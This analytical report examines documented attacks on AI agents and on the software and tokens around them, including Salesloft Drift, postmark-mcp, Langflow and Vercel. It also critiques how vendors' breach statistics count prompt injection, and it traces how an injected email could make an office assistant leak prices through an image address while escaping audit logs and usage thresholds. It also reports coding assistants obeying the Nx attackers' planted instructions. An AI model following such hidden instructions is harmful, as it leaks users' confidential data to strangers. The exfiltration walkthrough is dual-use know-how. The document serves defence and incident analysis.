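| Coding agent | Amazon Q, July 2025 | Observed attempt | AWS confirmed the altered release and said the code failed | No assistant is known to have received the text |
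| Coding agent | Cline, January and February 2026 | Observed attempt, with success probable | Cline confirmed the misuse of its token | No published log shows the agent obeying |
| Customer-facing agent | Meta's support assistant, April to May 2026 | Confirmed exploitation | Meta | A missing software check may explain it without any deception of the model |
| Office assistant | EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ForcedLeak | Demonstration | Microsoft and Salesforce fixed the flaws | The known attackers were researchers |

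Coding agents account for three of the four cases outside the laboratory, but only one of the two with confirmed exploitation. The one case that didn't involve a coding agent had more victims. Meta reported up to 20,225 stolen accounts, while GitGuardian found 95 computers on which a coding assistant had followed the Nx attackers' instructions. With so few cases, one more could change either comparison.

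Attackers have good reasons to choose coding agents. Such an agent can often run any command, so obeying one malicious instruction may be enough to give an attacker control of the computer. At Cline, one installation command would have started the whole chain. EchoLeak, by contrast, had to get past several separate defences to extract text from Copilot, which could not run programs for the attacker. Coding agents also often work close to valuable credentials. The Nx and Cline tokens each allowed an attacker to send software to thousands of other people, whereas a stolen email usually exposes only the people and business it concerns.

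Public projects also make these agents easier to study before an attack. An attacker can read the project's configuration to learn which agent will process a bug report and what it is allowed to do, whereas an outsider attacking a company's Copilot has to guess.

But coding attacks are also easier for outsiders to investigate. The Nx script published the stolen data on GitHub, where GitGuardian could count the lists the assistants had made. GH Archive preserved the title of the Cline bug report after it had disappeared from GitHub. Amazon's altered code was in a public repository. Bargury found the hostile text without Cline's help, but someone investigating an attack on Copilot would need records from Microsoft or the customer.

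The Instagram case became public partly because the attackers posted their method and defaced well-known accounts. Its scale became known because US state laws require companies to report certain breaches of personal data. A theft from the pump manufacturer's email assistant might involve only price quotations, which contain little or no personal data, and a thief who wanted to use them would have no reason to publicize the theft. It could easily escape both public investigation and mandatory reporting. The prominence of coding agents therefore reflects some mixture of greater danger and better visibility, and these four cases are too few to show how much each contributes.

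## Which breaches came through the software and credentials around an AI agent?

In the Nx attack, the attackers did far more damage with stolen tokens than through the coding assistants that followed their instructions. Attackers also needed only tokens to carry out the theft that reached the most companies through a business agent's connections. Neither Google's report on that theft nor the vendor's mentions any attempt to deceive the agent.

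One way to judge how much AI mattered in a breach is to ask whether the attacker could still have got in and taken the same data if the product had no language model but kept the same connections, permissions and stored credentials. If so, the breach was an ordinary software attack or credential theft. CodeWall's entry into the database of McKinsey's Lilli is an easy example, because it used SQL injection, which works on any carelessly built web application.

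### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. The Record describes it as an AI chatbot business that Salesloft, which makes sales software, had bought the year before. Companies typically connect Drift to other systems, especially Salesforce, to keep track of their contacts.

An administrator sets up such a connection by logging in to Salesforce once and authorising Drift. Salesforce then issues OAuth tokens, which are long strings of characters that Drift presents in place of a password. An access token usually expires soon, but a refresh token lets Drift get new ones without anyone logging in again. Drift held tokens for many customers, so an intruder who broke into Drift could enter those customers' systems without attacking each company separately.

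According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up automated jobs. The intruder then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. Mandiant, a Google-owned incident response firm that Salesloft hired, dated the earliest activity to 22 March. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account, and Mandiant's published summary doesn't explain it either.

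*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report, describes what the attacker did with the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. The attacker first counted the accounts, possible sales, users and support cases in each customer's Salesforce system. The attacker then exported data, using one query for the names, job titles, email addresses and phone numbers of the 20 active users who had logged in most recently, and another for up to 10,000 support cases. Salesloft published one of the attacker's queries, which read the subjects, descriptions and comments of cases, 2,000 at a time.

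Support cases are valuable to a thief because people reporting a technical problem sometimes paste in a password or key. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attacker mainly wanted such credentials, because the attacker searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) adds that in one of the thefts CrowdStrike investigated, the attacker tried to use exposed credentials to get into the customer's other accounts.

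The attacker's program sent its queries straight to Salesforce, which accepted them because the tokens were genuine. The chatbot played no part in the attack. The program used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which suggests that someone built it to collect data from many organisations in turn.

Salesloft first said only that it had "detected a security issue in the Drift application", and it has not publicly explained what it noticed. Field Effect, a security company, dates the confirmation to 19 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, about five months after the intrusion began. The attacker had deleted the query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived. According to Salesloft, real Drift traffic came from a known set of internet addresses, whereas the attacker connected from rented cloud servers and through Tor, a network that hides a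 user's location. A customer could therefore find the theft in its connection logs.

The breach also affected customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce, although Salesloft's first notice had said it did not. On 28 August Google reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. Google now advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

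The number of victims is uncertain. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, some of which may have lost nothing. The Hacker News also reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the breach affected them, but that figure leaves out any victim that had not come forward. At least one affected company, the search software maker Elastic, was not notified. It investigated because it used Drift, and found its Salesforce data untouched but one email account exposed through Drift Email.

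Drift is the clearest case under the counterfactual test. Companies used scripted website chat tools before language models were common, and one with the same Salesforce connection would have held the same tokens. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft attributes the campaign to the compromised GitHub account rather than to a weakness in Drift. That is generous to its own product, since the intruder took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. But the weakness was in how Salesloft protected its accounts and secrets, and nothing in Mandiant's findings points to the model.

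### The postmark-mcp connector

An assistant needs a connector for each outside service it uses. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a small program called an MCP server lets the assistant take actions such as sending an email. In 2025 somebody published a connector called postmark-mcp on npm, the registry that also carried the malicious Nx packages. It appeared to belong to Postmark, a service companies use to send email from their software.

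The connector worked normally for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, added a line of code that blind-copied an outsider on every email the connector sent. The security company Koi found the change with its automatic scanner, and the developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him. Postmark confirmed that the package was an impersonation and that its own service was unaffected.

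When the assistant used the connector to send a message, the connector's code added an outside address as a hidden recipient, so a model that refused every hostile instruction would have leaked just as much email. Some accounts wrongly give the model a role in the theft. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* says the added line "told agents using it" to copy in the outside address. Koi also writes at one point as if the assistant followed an instruction to copy the emails, but elsewhere explains that the assistant could not detect the hidden recipient and saw only a working email tool.

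Koi openly guessed at the scale of the leak. It took 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, 3,000 to 15,000 emails would have leaked daily. ThaiCERT counts just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package was removed, barely more than one week at Koi's rate. Some of those would have been of the 15 clean versions, and one user or automated system can download a package several times. In *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails*, Expert Insights warns that the real scope may have been smaller, but it also presents Koi's daily figure as the total.

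Neither Koi nor Postmark names a company whose email reached the attacker. The malicious release is certain, and the altered version would have leaked any email sent through it, but without a victim's account, the amount of email the attacker received is unknown.

An ordinary invoicing program with the same line in its email code would also have sent a copy of every invoice to the outsider, without checking whether something was wrong. This weakens the argument by Koi, which sells protection against such packages, that connectors are different because an assistant uses them hundreds of times without such a check. Koi argues more convincingly that connectors enter a company differently, because developers install them on their own and they appear in no inventory or supplier review. Postmark had also not published its own connector on npm, so a developer who looked there for one by name would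 have found only the impostor's.

### Langflow

Langflow is a tool for building AI agents by dragging components together on a screen, and some users leave its server open to the internet. Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025) explains that in versions before 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server could run code on it without logging in, by sending the code to a web address meant for checking it.

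Langflow's developers released a fix in March 2025, and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May, according to the National Vulnerability Database. In June, *News Flodrix botnet targets vulnerable Langflow servers* (Paganini, 2025) reported that attackers were using the flaw to install Flodrix. This malware adds a server to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that can flood a target with traffic. CrowdStrike reports that numerous attackers have used the flaw since April 2025 to steal credentials, keep their access and install malware. They included operators of the Cerber ransomware, who distributed hundreds of ransom notes. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many companies were affected, and the number of notes doesn't show this because ransomware often leaves one in every folder it encrypts.

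Attackers were still using the flaw in 2026. That July, the cloud security company Sysdig described an attacker it named JADEPUFFER, which used the flaw to enter an organisation's Langflow server and then ran a destructive attack on a database at its main target. Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer* (2026) adds that the intruder took credentials for cloud services and AI providers from the Langflow host. Sysdig assesses that a language model ran the whole operation. That model was the attacker's own tool, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, and it did not control any agent the victim had built on Langflow. SecurityWeek's headline *Agentic AI Used to Conduct Ransomware Attack via Langflow* is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily think it meant that a business agent had been hijacked.

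The Langflow flaw let attackers run code on a server without logging in. They needed no action from users, although CrowdStrike writes that they "abused users' trust in AI development platforms". The flaw did not depend on a language model, and it would have left delivery-planning software equally open. But a server for building agents is likely to hold keys to the models and business systems those agents use, so it can be worth more to an attacker than its size suggests.

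### Vercel

Vercel, which runs websites and web applications for other companies, disclosed in April 2026 that an intruder had entered some of its internal systems. Press reports traced the breach to an AI tool, and Vercel (2026) confirms this in its bulletin. The incident began with a compromise of Context.ai, whose AI tool a Vercel employee used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached an internal environment.

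The attacker read Vercel customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program loads when it starts and often include database passwords and API keys. Customers can mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value later. The attacker decrypted variables without that mark. Vercel calls the stolen values "non-sensitive" because of how it stored them, but it told customers to replace any keys and passwords among them.

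Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes how Vercel, which was not a customer, came to depend on Context.ai's security. In June 2025 Context.ai launched AI Office Suite, a consumer product with agents that produced presentations, documents and spreadsheets and could, with users' permission, act in their other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google settings apparently allowed. In March 2026 an intruder got into Context.ai's systems on Amazon's cloud. Context.ai stopped the intrusion, hired CrowdStrike to investigate and informed one customer. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens.

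Vercel and Context.ai agree on the attacker's route, but Vercel emphasises a compromised supplier, while Context.ai emphasises Vercel's settings. Neither explains how a token for an office tool let the attacker take over the employee's whole account. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February 2026, which Context.ai doesn't mention in its statement.

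Vercel has not published the number of affected customers. It first identified "a limited subset" and later found a small number of additional accounts. In its logs, it also found a few customer accounts with signs of compromise from another source, which it treated as separate from the April incident. The Hacker News (2026) reports that someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and offered the data for $2 million. Vercel's bulletin doesn't confirm that claim. The company closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

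Arcade, a company that sells security for agents, argues that the breach involved neither prompt injection nor a fault in a language model. It blames the old practice of letting an outside application store many users' long-lived tokens, which carry broad permissions. Arcade benefits if companies see stored tokens as the problem, but its description fits both first-hand accounts. A calendar tool that held the same token would have given the attacker the same access.

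However, the counterfactual test is less decisive here than with Drift, because it assumes that the token would have existed even without agents. Context.ai asked for access to other applications so that its agents could act in them. If it had offered a presentation program without agents, it would have had little reason to ask, and the employee might never have granted "Allow All".

### What AI adoption added

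All four breaches could have happened without a language model once the permissions and software were in place. It is harder to say whether AI put those permissions and software in place.

Broad permissions have the strongest link to AI, mainly because of the Vercel breach. An agent becomes more useful as it gains access to more systems, so suppliers have a reason to request broad access and users have a reason to agree. The link is weaker for the Drift breach, since sales tools exchanged data with customer databases long before they used language models. The stolen Drift tokens seem to have given access to more than a website chat needs, such as thousands of old support cases, but companies have been giving connected applications too much access for years.

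Companies that adopt AI also take on new suppliers. Context.ai's office suite was about nine months old when the intruder broke in, and the company later shut it down. The postmark-mcp developer found users because people wanted a new kind of connector. But Salesloft was an established supplier to large companies, and it still lost its customers' tokens.

There is little evidence that companies adopted these tools too hastily, though it is plausible. None of the first-hand accounts explains why the Vercel employee granted full access or why developers installed an unofficial connector. Employees were connecting unapproved applications to work accounts before there were AI agents, and attackers have always found servers that nobody had updated, so the attacks on old Langflow versions don't show that AI projects are especially careless. Showing that would require a comparison, for example between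 the permissions companies grant to AI tools and those they grant to other products from equally young suppliers.

### Should these breaches count as attacks on AI agents?

Many people already count these breaches as AI security incidents. The headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the Drift thefts to a "third-party AI agent". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025) treated Drift as a breach of an AI supplier and told clients to expect more such breaches. CrowdStrike (2026) listed the Langflow attacks and malicious AI servers under the heading "AI Is the New Attack Surface" in the press release for its threat report.

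The argument for counting these breaches is that a company deciding whether to connect an agent to its customer records needs to know every way such a connection has led to a loss. If a thief copies the records, it matters little to the customers whether the thief deceived the agent or stole its token, because the agent's access made the theft possible in both cases. A list that left out the Drift breach would make business agents look much safer than they have been.

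Those who object to counting these breaches as attacks on AI point to the cause. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the Vercel case "a double supply chain attack", since the intruder went through Context.ai to reach Vercel and through Vercel to reach its customers. A count of breaches at products that contain AI is also a poor measure of trends. Software companies are adding language models to products of every kind, so the count will rise even if criminals do nothing new, and it would eventually include most breaches of business software.

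CrowdStrike's report shows how unsettled the definition of an attack on AI is. It puts Langflow and postmark-mcp under "Threats to AI systems" but discusses Drift in its chapter on supply chain attacks, although Drift is a working chat agent and Langflow is only a tool for building agents. All three breaches count as attacks on AI if the term covers any product that includes or serves AI, but none counts if the attack has to work by influencing a model.

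The broader count is useful to a company judging the risk of giving an agent access, provided the company also considers how risky the same access would be in an ordinary application. It is unsuitable for judging whether agents follow instructions from strangers, because it includes cases such as Drift, where the attacker never tested this. A register of incidents can serve both purposes if it records the type of product and the attacker's way in separately. It would then list Drift as a chat agent, with customer tokens stolen from its supplier as the way in.

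## What do breach statistics and threat reports count?

Some totals in annual threat reports and breach surveys seem to show that prompt injection has already hit dozens of companies. For example, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote in a website summary of its *2026 Global Threat Report*, published on 24 February 2026, that attackers had "exploited legitimate GenAI tools at more than 90 organizations by injecting malicious prompts". It added that the prompts generated commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency.

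### The 90 organisations in CrowdStrike's summary

In the full report, CrowdStrike writes that its staff responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious Nx code, and that the code's creators had designed it to use the victims' own AI assistants to steal credentials and cryptocurrency. The number, the year and the intended targets of the theft match, so the two passages almost certainly describe the same event.

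CrowdStrike knows first-hand that the malicious code ran, because it helped the victims. But the code could run without exploiting any AI tool. Exploiting one also required a working assistant that followed the script's instructions, and CrowdStrike doesn't report how often this happened.

Other investigations of the Nx attack allow a rough estimate. Wiz and GitGuardian found an assistant on about half of the affected computers, and the assistant followed the script's instructions on 26 percent of those. If the same rates applied to CrowdStrike's 90 customers, with one affected computer each, assistants would have followed the instructions on about 12 computers. The true number could be higher, since some customers probably had several affected computers, or lower, if CrowdStrike's software stopped the script early.

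CrowdStrike also categorised the Nx case differently in its full report and its summary. The full report includes Nx in a passage on criminals who use AI to improve their technical work, next to ransomware groups that have chatbots write their scripts, but not in the passage on threats to AI systems. The summary includes the 90 organisations in a paragraph about attacks on companies' AI systems.

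"Injecting malicious prompts" is a defensible description of Nx, since the attackers did feed their own text to other people's assistants. But many readers will take it to mean prompt injection through a stranger's email, as in EchoLeak. CrowdStrike is much more cautious about that kind of attack in the full report, which describes a single case, the phishing email with hidden text aimed at mail triage tools, and concludes that such techniques "have not yet demonstrated consistent effectiveness at scale".

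Another prominent figure, CrowdStrike's 89 percent rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", covers attacks by groups that use AI, not attacks on AI. CrowdStrike seems to have counted everything these groups did, whether or not AI played a part. It reports that all intrusions by the ransomware group it calls PUNK SPIDER rose by 134 percent, to 198. The same report has a chart of AI threats that covers four groups, including PUNK SPIDER, and one of the four increases shown is also 134 percent.

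### IBM's share and price for prompt injection

For IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* study, the research firm Ponemon Institute interviews staff at breached companies. IBM sponsors the study, analyses the data and publishes the results. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), roughly one in five reported an attack on AI models or applications, and 92 percent of those lacked proper AI access controls. Incidents involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million.

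IBM doesn't give the number of organisations behind that average in its article or press release, but other published figures set an upper limit. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the full study, gives the exact share with an AI incident as 21 percent, or about 126 organisations. The most common types of incident were misconfigured cloud systems and compromised applications, programming interfaces or plug-ins, each affecting 27 percent of that group, or about 34 organisations. Prompt injection must therefore have affected fewer.

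Of the 600 organisations in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), 13 percent (about 78) reported an AI incident that led to a breach. Prompt injection accounted for 17 percent of these (about 13 organisations). Another 8 percent of the full sample (about 48 organisations) did not know whether their breach had involved an AI incident. In announcing the report, IBM (2025) described the organisations with AI-related breaches as a small part of the population studied.

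If prompt injection's share stayed at 17 percent in 2026, the average cost of $5.89 million would be based on about 21 organisations. That is $0.9 million above the average for all breaches, and a single breach that cost $19 million more than the others would account for the difference. The costs are estimates that Ponemon extrapolated from interviews rather than took from company accounts.

The average also does not show what prompt injection itself cost. In the 2025 edition, an organisation could name several types of incident for the same breach, and the published shares add up to 107 percent. If the 2026 interviews worked the same way, the full cost of a breach involving both a prompt injection and a cloud misconfiguration would have counted towards both averages.

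### What the interviewees may have meant

IBM's 2025 report gives the wording of its question about shadow AI, which means AI tools that employees use without approval. For attacks on a company's own AI, it only describes the category, as "a security incident on an AI model or application" that resulted in a breach. The 2026 descriptions of this category vary. IBM's press release (2026) refers to breaches "targeting" AI models or applications. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), from the law firm Baker Donelson, describes incidents that compromised AI systems, training data or infrastructure.

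These differences matter for cases like Salesloft Drift. A company that lost customer records through stolen Drift tokens might reasonably say that it had a security incident on an AI application, because Drift is a chat agent. It might also say that nobody had targeted its AI. The thefts fall within the 2026 study period, so some of the affected organisations may be among IBM's 126.

The types of incident also overlap. IBM describes model evasion as an attempt to make a model misbehave by manipulating its input, which also fits prompt injection, so an interviewee could have put the same event under either name. In 2025, about 19 organisations reported model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a model's training data by studying its answers. That number is surprisingly high for an attack that can look like someone asking the model ordinary questions, so interviewees may not have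 used the technical terms carefully.

The roughly 13 organisations with prompt injection in the 2025 edition had their breaches between March 2024 and February 2025, before the best-documented real cases, from the Amazon Q extension to Meta's support assistant. Ponemon promised confidentiality, so its interviews could have revealed attacks that the victims never made public. The interviewees may also have used "prompt injection" loosely, for example for a customer who talked a website chatbot into saying something embarrassing, although IBM's category requires that a breach followed. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because Ponemon collected no information that would identify the organisations and IBM describes none of the incidents.

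### A sample of breached companies

IBM's press release states, "More than 20% of organizations reported a breach targeting AI models or applications", but omits that Ponemon recruited only organisations that had suffered a breach. The 21 percent figure is therefore the share of breached organisations with an AI incident. To get the share of all organisations, one would multiply it by the proportion that suffer a breach in a given year. If that proportion were 5 percent, about 1 percent of all organisations would have had an AI-related breach; if it were 30 percent, about 6 percent would have. IBM's study has no data on companies without a breach, so it cannot show which is closer.

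Even for breached companies, 21 percent is not a reliable estimate. Ponemon chose the sample by judgement, so IBM warns that nobody can calculate margins of error. IBM also believes the sample leans towards companies with mature security programmes, and it did not test whether companies that declined to take part were different. It excluded very small and very large breaches when calculating average costs. In 2025 the smallest breach in the study involved 2,960 records. A leak of one confidential email, which EchoLeak could have caused in Copilot, would fall far below that.

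The increase from 13 to 21 percent has similar problems. Ponemon recruits different organisations each year, and more companies had AI systems to attack in 2026. If companies adopt AI faster than attackers start targeting it, the share of breaches involving AI can rise while the risk to each AI system falls.

IBM's figure of 92 percent without proper access controls also doesn't show that such controls would have prevented the attacks. Emerging Europe reports that only 40 percent of all the breached organisations applied access controls to AI models and data, so going without them was common. Someone whose AI has just suffered a breach is also likely to judge its controls inadequate. The controls include restricting access by job role and requiring a second proof of identity at login. They would help against stolen passwords, but EchoLeak worked with the permissions of an employee who had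 logged in properly.

The causes IBM found most often, compromised plug-ins and misconfigured cloud systems, match the public record. Both are weaknesses in the surrounding software, which is also where intruders got in at Salesloft and Context.ai. IBM concludes that many of the breaches stemmed from weaknesses in the breached companies' wider systems, not from flaws in a particular model.

### Whether Verizon's scheme could record a prompt injection

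Verizon, the US telecoms company, bases its annual report on cases from almost a hundred contributors, including incident responders, police forces and insurers. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 incidents from October 2024 to November 2025, of which over 22,000 were confirmed breaches. Verizon counts a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. IBM's definition also includes events in which confidential data was "potentially put at risk", so it could cover the case in which a filter held the pump manufacturer's quotations. Verizon's definition could not.

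Verizon uses a public coding scheme called VERIS to compare cases from its many contributors. VERIS sorts the causes of incidents into seven categories: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. None is specific to AI. A theft through EchoLeak would fit best under hacking, because Verizon describes social attacks as influencing human behaviour, and EchoLeak manipulates software.

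The VERIS scheme could record a prompt injection, but the total for hacking would not distinguish it from the use of a stolen password. VERIS also has finer codes within each category, such as one for SQL injection. Prompt injection could be counted separately only if it had its own code and the contributor knew it had happened. Verizon writes that it often lacks the very specific details of an incident, and with an office assistant those details may exist only in the vendor's logs.

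Two of the five main topics in Verizon's executive summary concern AI, but neither is about attacks on a company's own assistant. One is attackers' use of AI. The median attacker in that analysis had sought AI help with 15 known attack techniques, and some with 40 or 50. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) explains that Verizon worked on the analysis with Anthropic, so the figure describes people who misuse AI platforms and doesn't show how many attackers use AI. The other is shadow AI, where the concern is employees who paste source code or documents into unapproved tools.

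Verizon's data probably includes the Drift thefts under another heading, third-party breaches, which made up 48 percent of the total. TechTarget lists one type in which the intruder enters through a supplier connected to the victim's systems. That description fits Drift, but it fits any other connected sales tool equally well.

Verizon's report gives no figure for prompt injection, which is weak evidence that breaches involving it were rare. If they had made up several percent of the 22,000 breaches, contributors would probably have noticed, and Verizon would have had good reason to mention them in a report that focused so much on AI. But a few dozen cases could easily have gone unnoticed.

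The law firm BakerHostetler (2026) based its annual report on a smaller but similar collection of cases, more than 1,250 incidents in which it advised clients during 2025. In *The Risk Remains (Mostly) the Same*, Kobus (2026) writes that AI's role "appeared limited" when the firm began to analyse them that December. By March 2026 he thought a tipping point had passed, but his examples, better phishing and more automation, are again uses of AI by attackers.

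### How Verizon's 31 percent became a figure about AI

Verizon found that 31 percent of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software vulnerability, more than with any other method. The figure includes breaches with or without AI and excludes those caused by mistakes or misuse of legitimate access. But Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), links the figure to AI by stating that nearly a third of breaches start this way "in an AI world".

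Others then reported that phrase as a finding. Three days later, Thailand's national computer emergency team published *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), whose full headline puts such attacks at 31 percent of recent breaches. The news site Hackread did the same in *Verizon DBIR* (2026), with a headline that AI had helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31 percent of breaches. Verizon's executive summary contains no such finding.

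Verizon's press release also misstates a figure about employees. It says 45 percent use unapproved "shadow AI", up from 15 percent. In the executive summary, 45 percent is the share who regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not", so many of them may be using an assistant their employer bought.

### Stolen use of a company's models

CrowdStrike published another report in August 2026, based on the work of its threat hunters. In the press release, CrowdStrike (2026) describes AI as a tool, a target and a "force multiplier" for attackers. As an example of attackers abusing companies' language models, it cites a campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes.

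Such a campaign need not involve deceiving a model, because a thief with a company's cloud credentials can run large models at the company's expense. CrowdStrike lists "LLM abuse" beside credential theft and secret cryptocurrency mining, which suggests that it means this kind of theft. In a small example from its February report, CrowdStrike planted credentials for a decoy system in a public GitHub repository, and an intruder used them to try to start one of Anthropic's models in seven cloud regions.

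This is an attack on surrounding software, since the thief needs only the credentials. The number of requests is also a poor measure of the number of victims, because one stolen account could send them all.

Other figures in the August press release count things that readers could easily mistake for companies or attacks. A North Korean group inserted a malicious package into 131 components of Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. Those components are software packages, and each could have had many users or none. CrowdStrike also reports that "detection leads" triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people. A lead is something for an analyst to check, and an employee's coding agent could presumably trigger one while doing ordinary work.

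### An incident in which nobody was attacked

Incident databases list individual events, which should be easier to check than a percentage. The OECD's monitor includes CoSnitch, the Copilot flaw that Varonis found. Its entry, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), has the label "AI Incident", although the only known attackers were Varonis's own researchers.

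The monitor also has a label for hazards, but it classified this event as an incident. According to its machine-written explanation, the researchers' demonstration indicated "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm". A demonstrated pathway shows only that harm was possible, which would normally make the event a hazard. The entry also lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as affected, whereas Varonis described an attack on Copilot Personal.

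The OECD warns on the page that the information does not represent its official views, but a researcher who downloads the entries and counts the labels may never see that warning. Such a count would put CoSnitch in the same category as the Instagram account thefts. A total of the AI Incident Database's entries would also omit the word "reportedly", which the database uses in its account of the Cline attack.

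| Source and figure | Unit counted | Evidence grade | What can be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, February 2026: more than 90 | Customers whose systems ran the malicious Nx code | Confirmed exploitation for the code, no grade for the assistants | The Nx attack reached at least 90 organisations, but an unknown number of assistants obeyed |
| CrowdStrike, August 2026: nearly 200,000 | Requests to AI models in one campaign | Reported by a security company, probably an attack on surrounding software | Attackers abuse companies' access to models, with no indication of how many companies |
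| IBM, 2025: 17 percent of AI incidents | About 13 breached organisations | Anonymous reports by victims, impossible to check | Some victims believed that prompt injection had played a part in their breach |
| IBM, 2026: $5.89 million | Average cost at fewer than about 34 breached organisations | Anonymous reports by victims, impossible to check | These breaches were expensive, but not necessarily because of prompt injection |
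| IBM, 2026: 21 percent | About 126 of 602 breached organisations | Mixed, with both classes of attack included | AI incidents were fairly common in this sample, which gives no rate for all companies |
| Verizon, 2026: over 22,000 | Breaches with confirmed disclosure of data | Confirmed breaches, with no separate figure for prompt injection | Prompt injection was probably not a common cause of known breaches up to November 2025 |
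| BakerHostetler, 2026: more than 1,250 | Incidents on which the firm advised clients | Handled first-hand, but published only in summary | AI played a limited part in the firm's cases from 2025 |
| OECD, August 2026: one "AI Incident" | A flaw that researchers found in Copilot | Demonstration | The attack was possible, and no victim is known |

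## How would an organisation recognise an attack through its assistant?

The companies in IBM's study could report a prompt injection only if someone there had recognised it. Recognising one is difficult with an office assistant, because a theft leaves traces in systems run by different companies, and most of the traces look harmless on their own.

### The traces of one theft

Suppose the pump manufacturer's assistant can search mail and files but can't send email. The stranger therefore hides a paragraph in an email instructing it to look up the firm's open quotations and write the customers' names and prices into the address of an image. The email arrives on Monday, and on Friday a saleswoman asks the assistant to summarise the week's enquiries. The assistant finds the email, searches the quotations and writes a summary with the image at the end. Her browser requests the image from one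 of the vendor's own services, which then requests it from the stranger's server using the address that contains the prices. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got data out this way.

| Stage | Trace | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | The stored message, with the hidden paragraph in its code | The firm, unless somebody deletes it |
| The assistant reads the email | A retrieval record listing the items it used | The vendor, which lets the firm search it |
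| The saleswoman asks and gets an answer | The text of the prompt and the answer | The vendor, often in a separate store with tighter access |
| The assistant searches the quotations | A record of the tool call and the files it returned | The vendor, or the firm if it built the agent itself |
| The browser loads the image | A request to the vendor's service, then one to the stranger's server | The firm may log the first request and the vendor the second, which the stranger's server also receives |

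To prove that the email caused the theft, an investigator has to connect these traces. The stored message must appear among the items the assistant retrieved on Friday, which shows that the hidden paragraph reached the model. The assistant must have searched the quotations in the same interaction, and the saleswoman's question must not explain that search. The image address in the answer must match the one that the vendor's service requested, and the text in that address must match the firm's real prices.

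If one record is missing, another explanation remains possible. Without the text of the answer, the firm knows only that the assistant read an odd email and some quotations for the same question. It might well have used the quotations to write a good summary of sales enquiries. Without the vendor's record of the outgoing request, the firm can show that the assistant wrote the prices into a web address, but not that anyone outside received them.

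### Why the theft looks like ordinary work

None of these steps breaks a rule that ordinary monitoring enforces. The saleswoman has logged in properly from her own desk. She is allowed to read the quotations, and so is an assistant that works with her permissions. Her browser contacts an address belonging to the vendor, which the firm can't block without breaking the assistant. SearchLeak also began with a link to a genuine microsoft.com address, and The Next Web notes that phishing and web filters were unlikely to flag it.

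Unusually heavy use is a common warning sign of theft, but it is unlikely to reveal this one, which takes a single question. In June, Microsoft (2026) published a playbook for investigating Copilot activity. According to the technology news site TechInformed, Microsoft suggests checking any user with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, and warns that power users, automated workflows and testing can produce the same pattern. The saleswoman's activity would fall far below that threshold.

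The first prompt may not show what the attacker took, either. In Reprompt, the later instructions came from the attacker's server and never appeared in the link. Varonis, in a report quoted by The Hacker News, explains that the server could adapt its requests to earlier answers, for example by asking for more sensitive details once an answer had revealed the victim's industry. If the pump firm's assistant could open web pages, the stranger could do something similar by putting a web address in the email and the instructions on the page, then emptying the page after the theft.

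### How a stolen password gets the blame

The firm might discover the theft only two months later, when a customer mentions that a rival has undercut every line of a confidential quotation. The IT manager would probably start by checking who had opened that quotation. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that when Copilot reads a file in Microsoft 365, the log shows a separate "CopilotInteraction" record instead of showing that the user opened the file. A search for ordinary file access would therefore miss Friday's theft, and a wider search would turn up the saleswoman's account.

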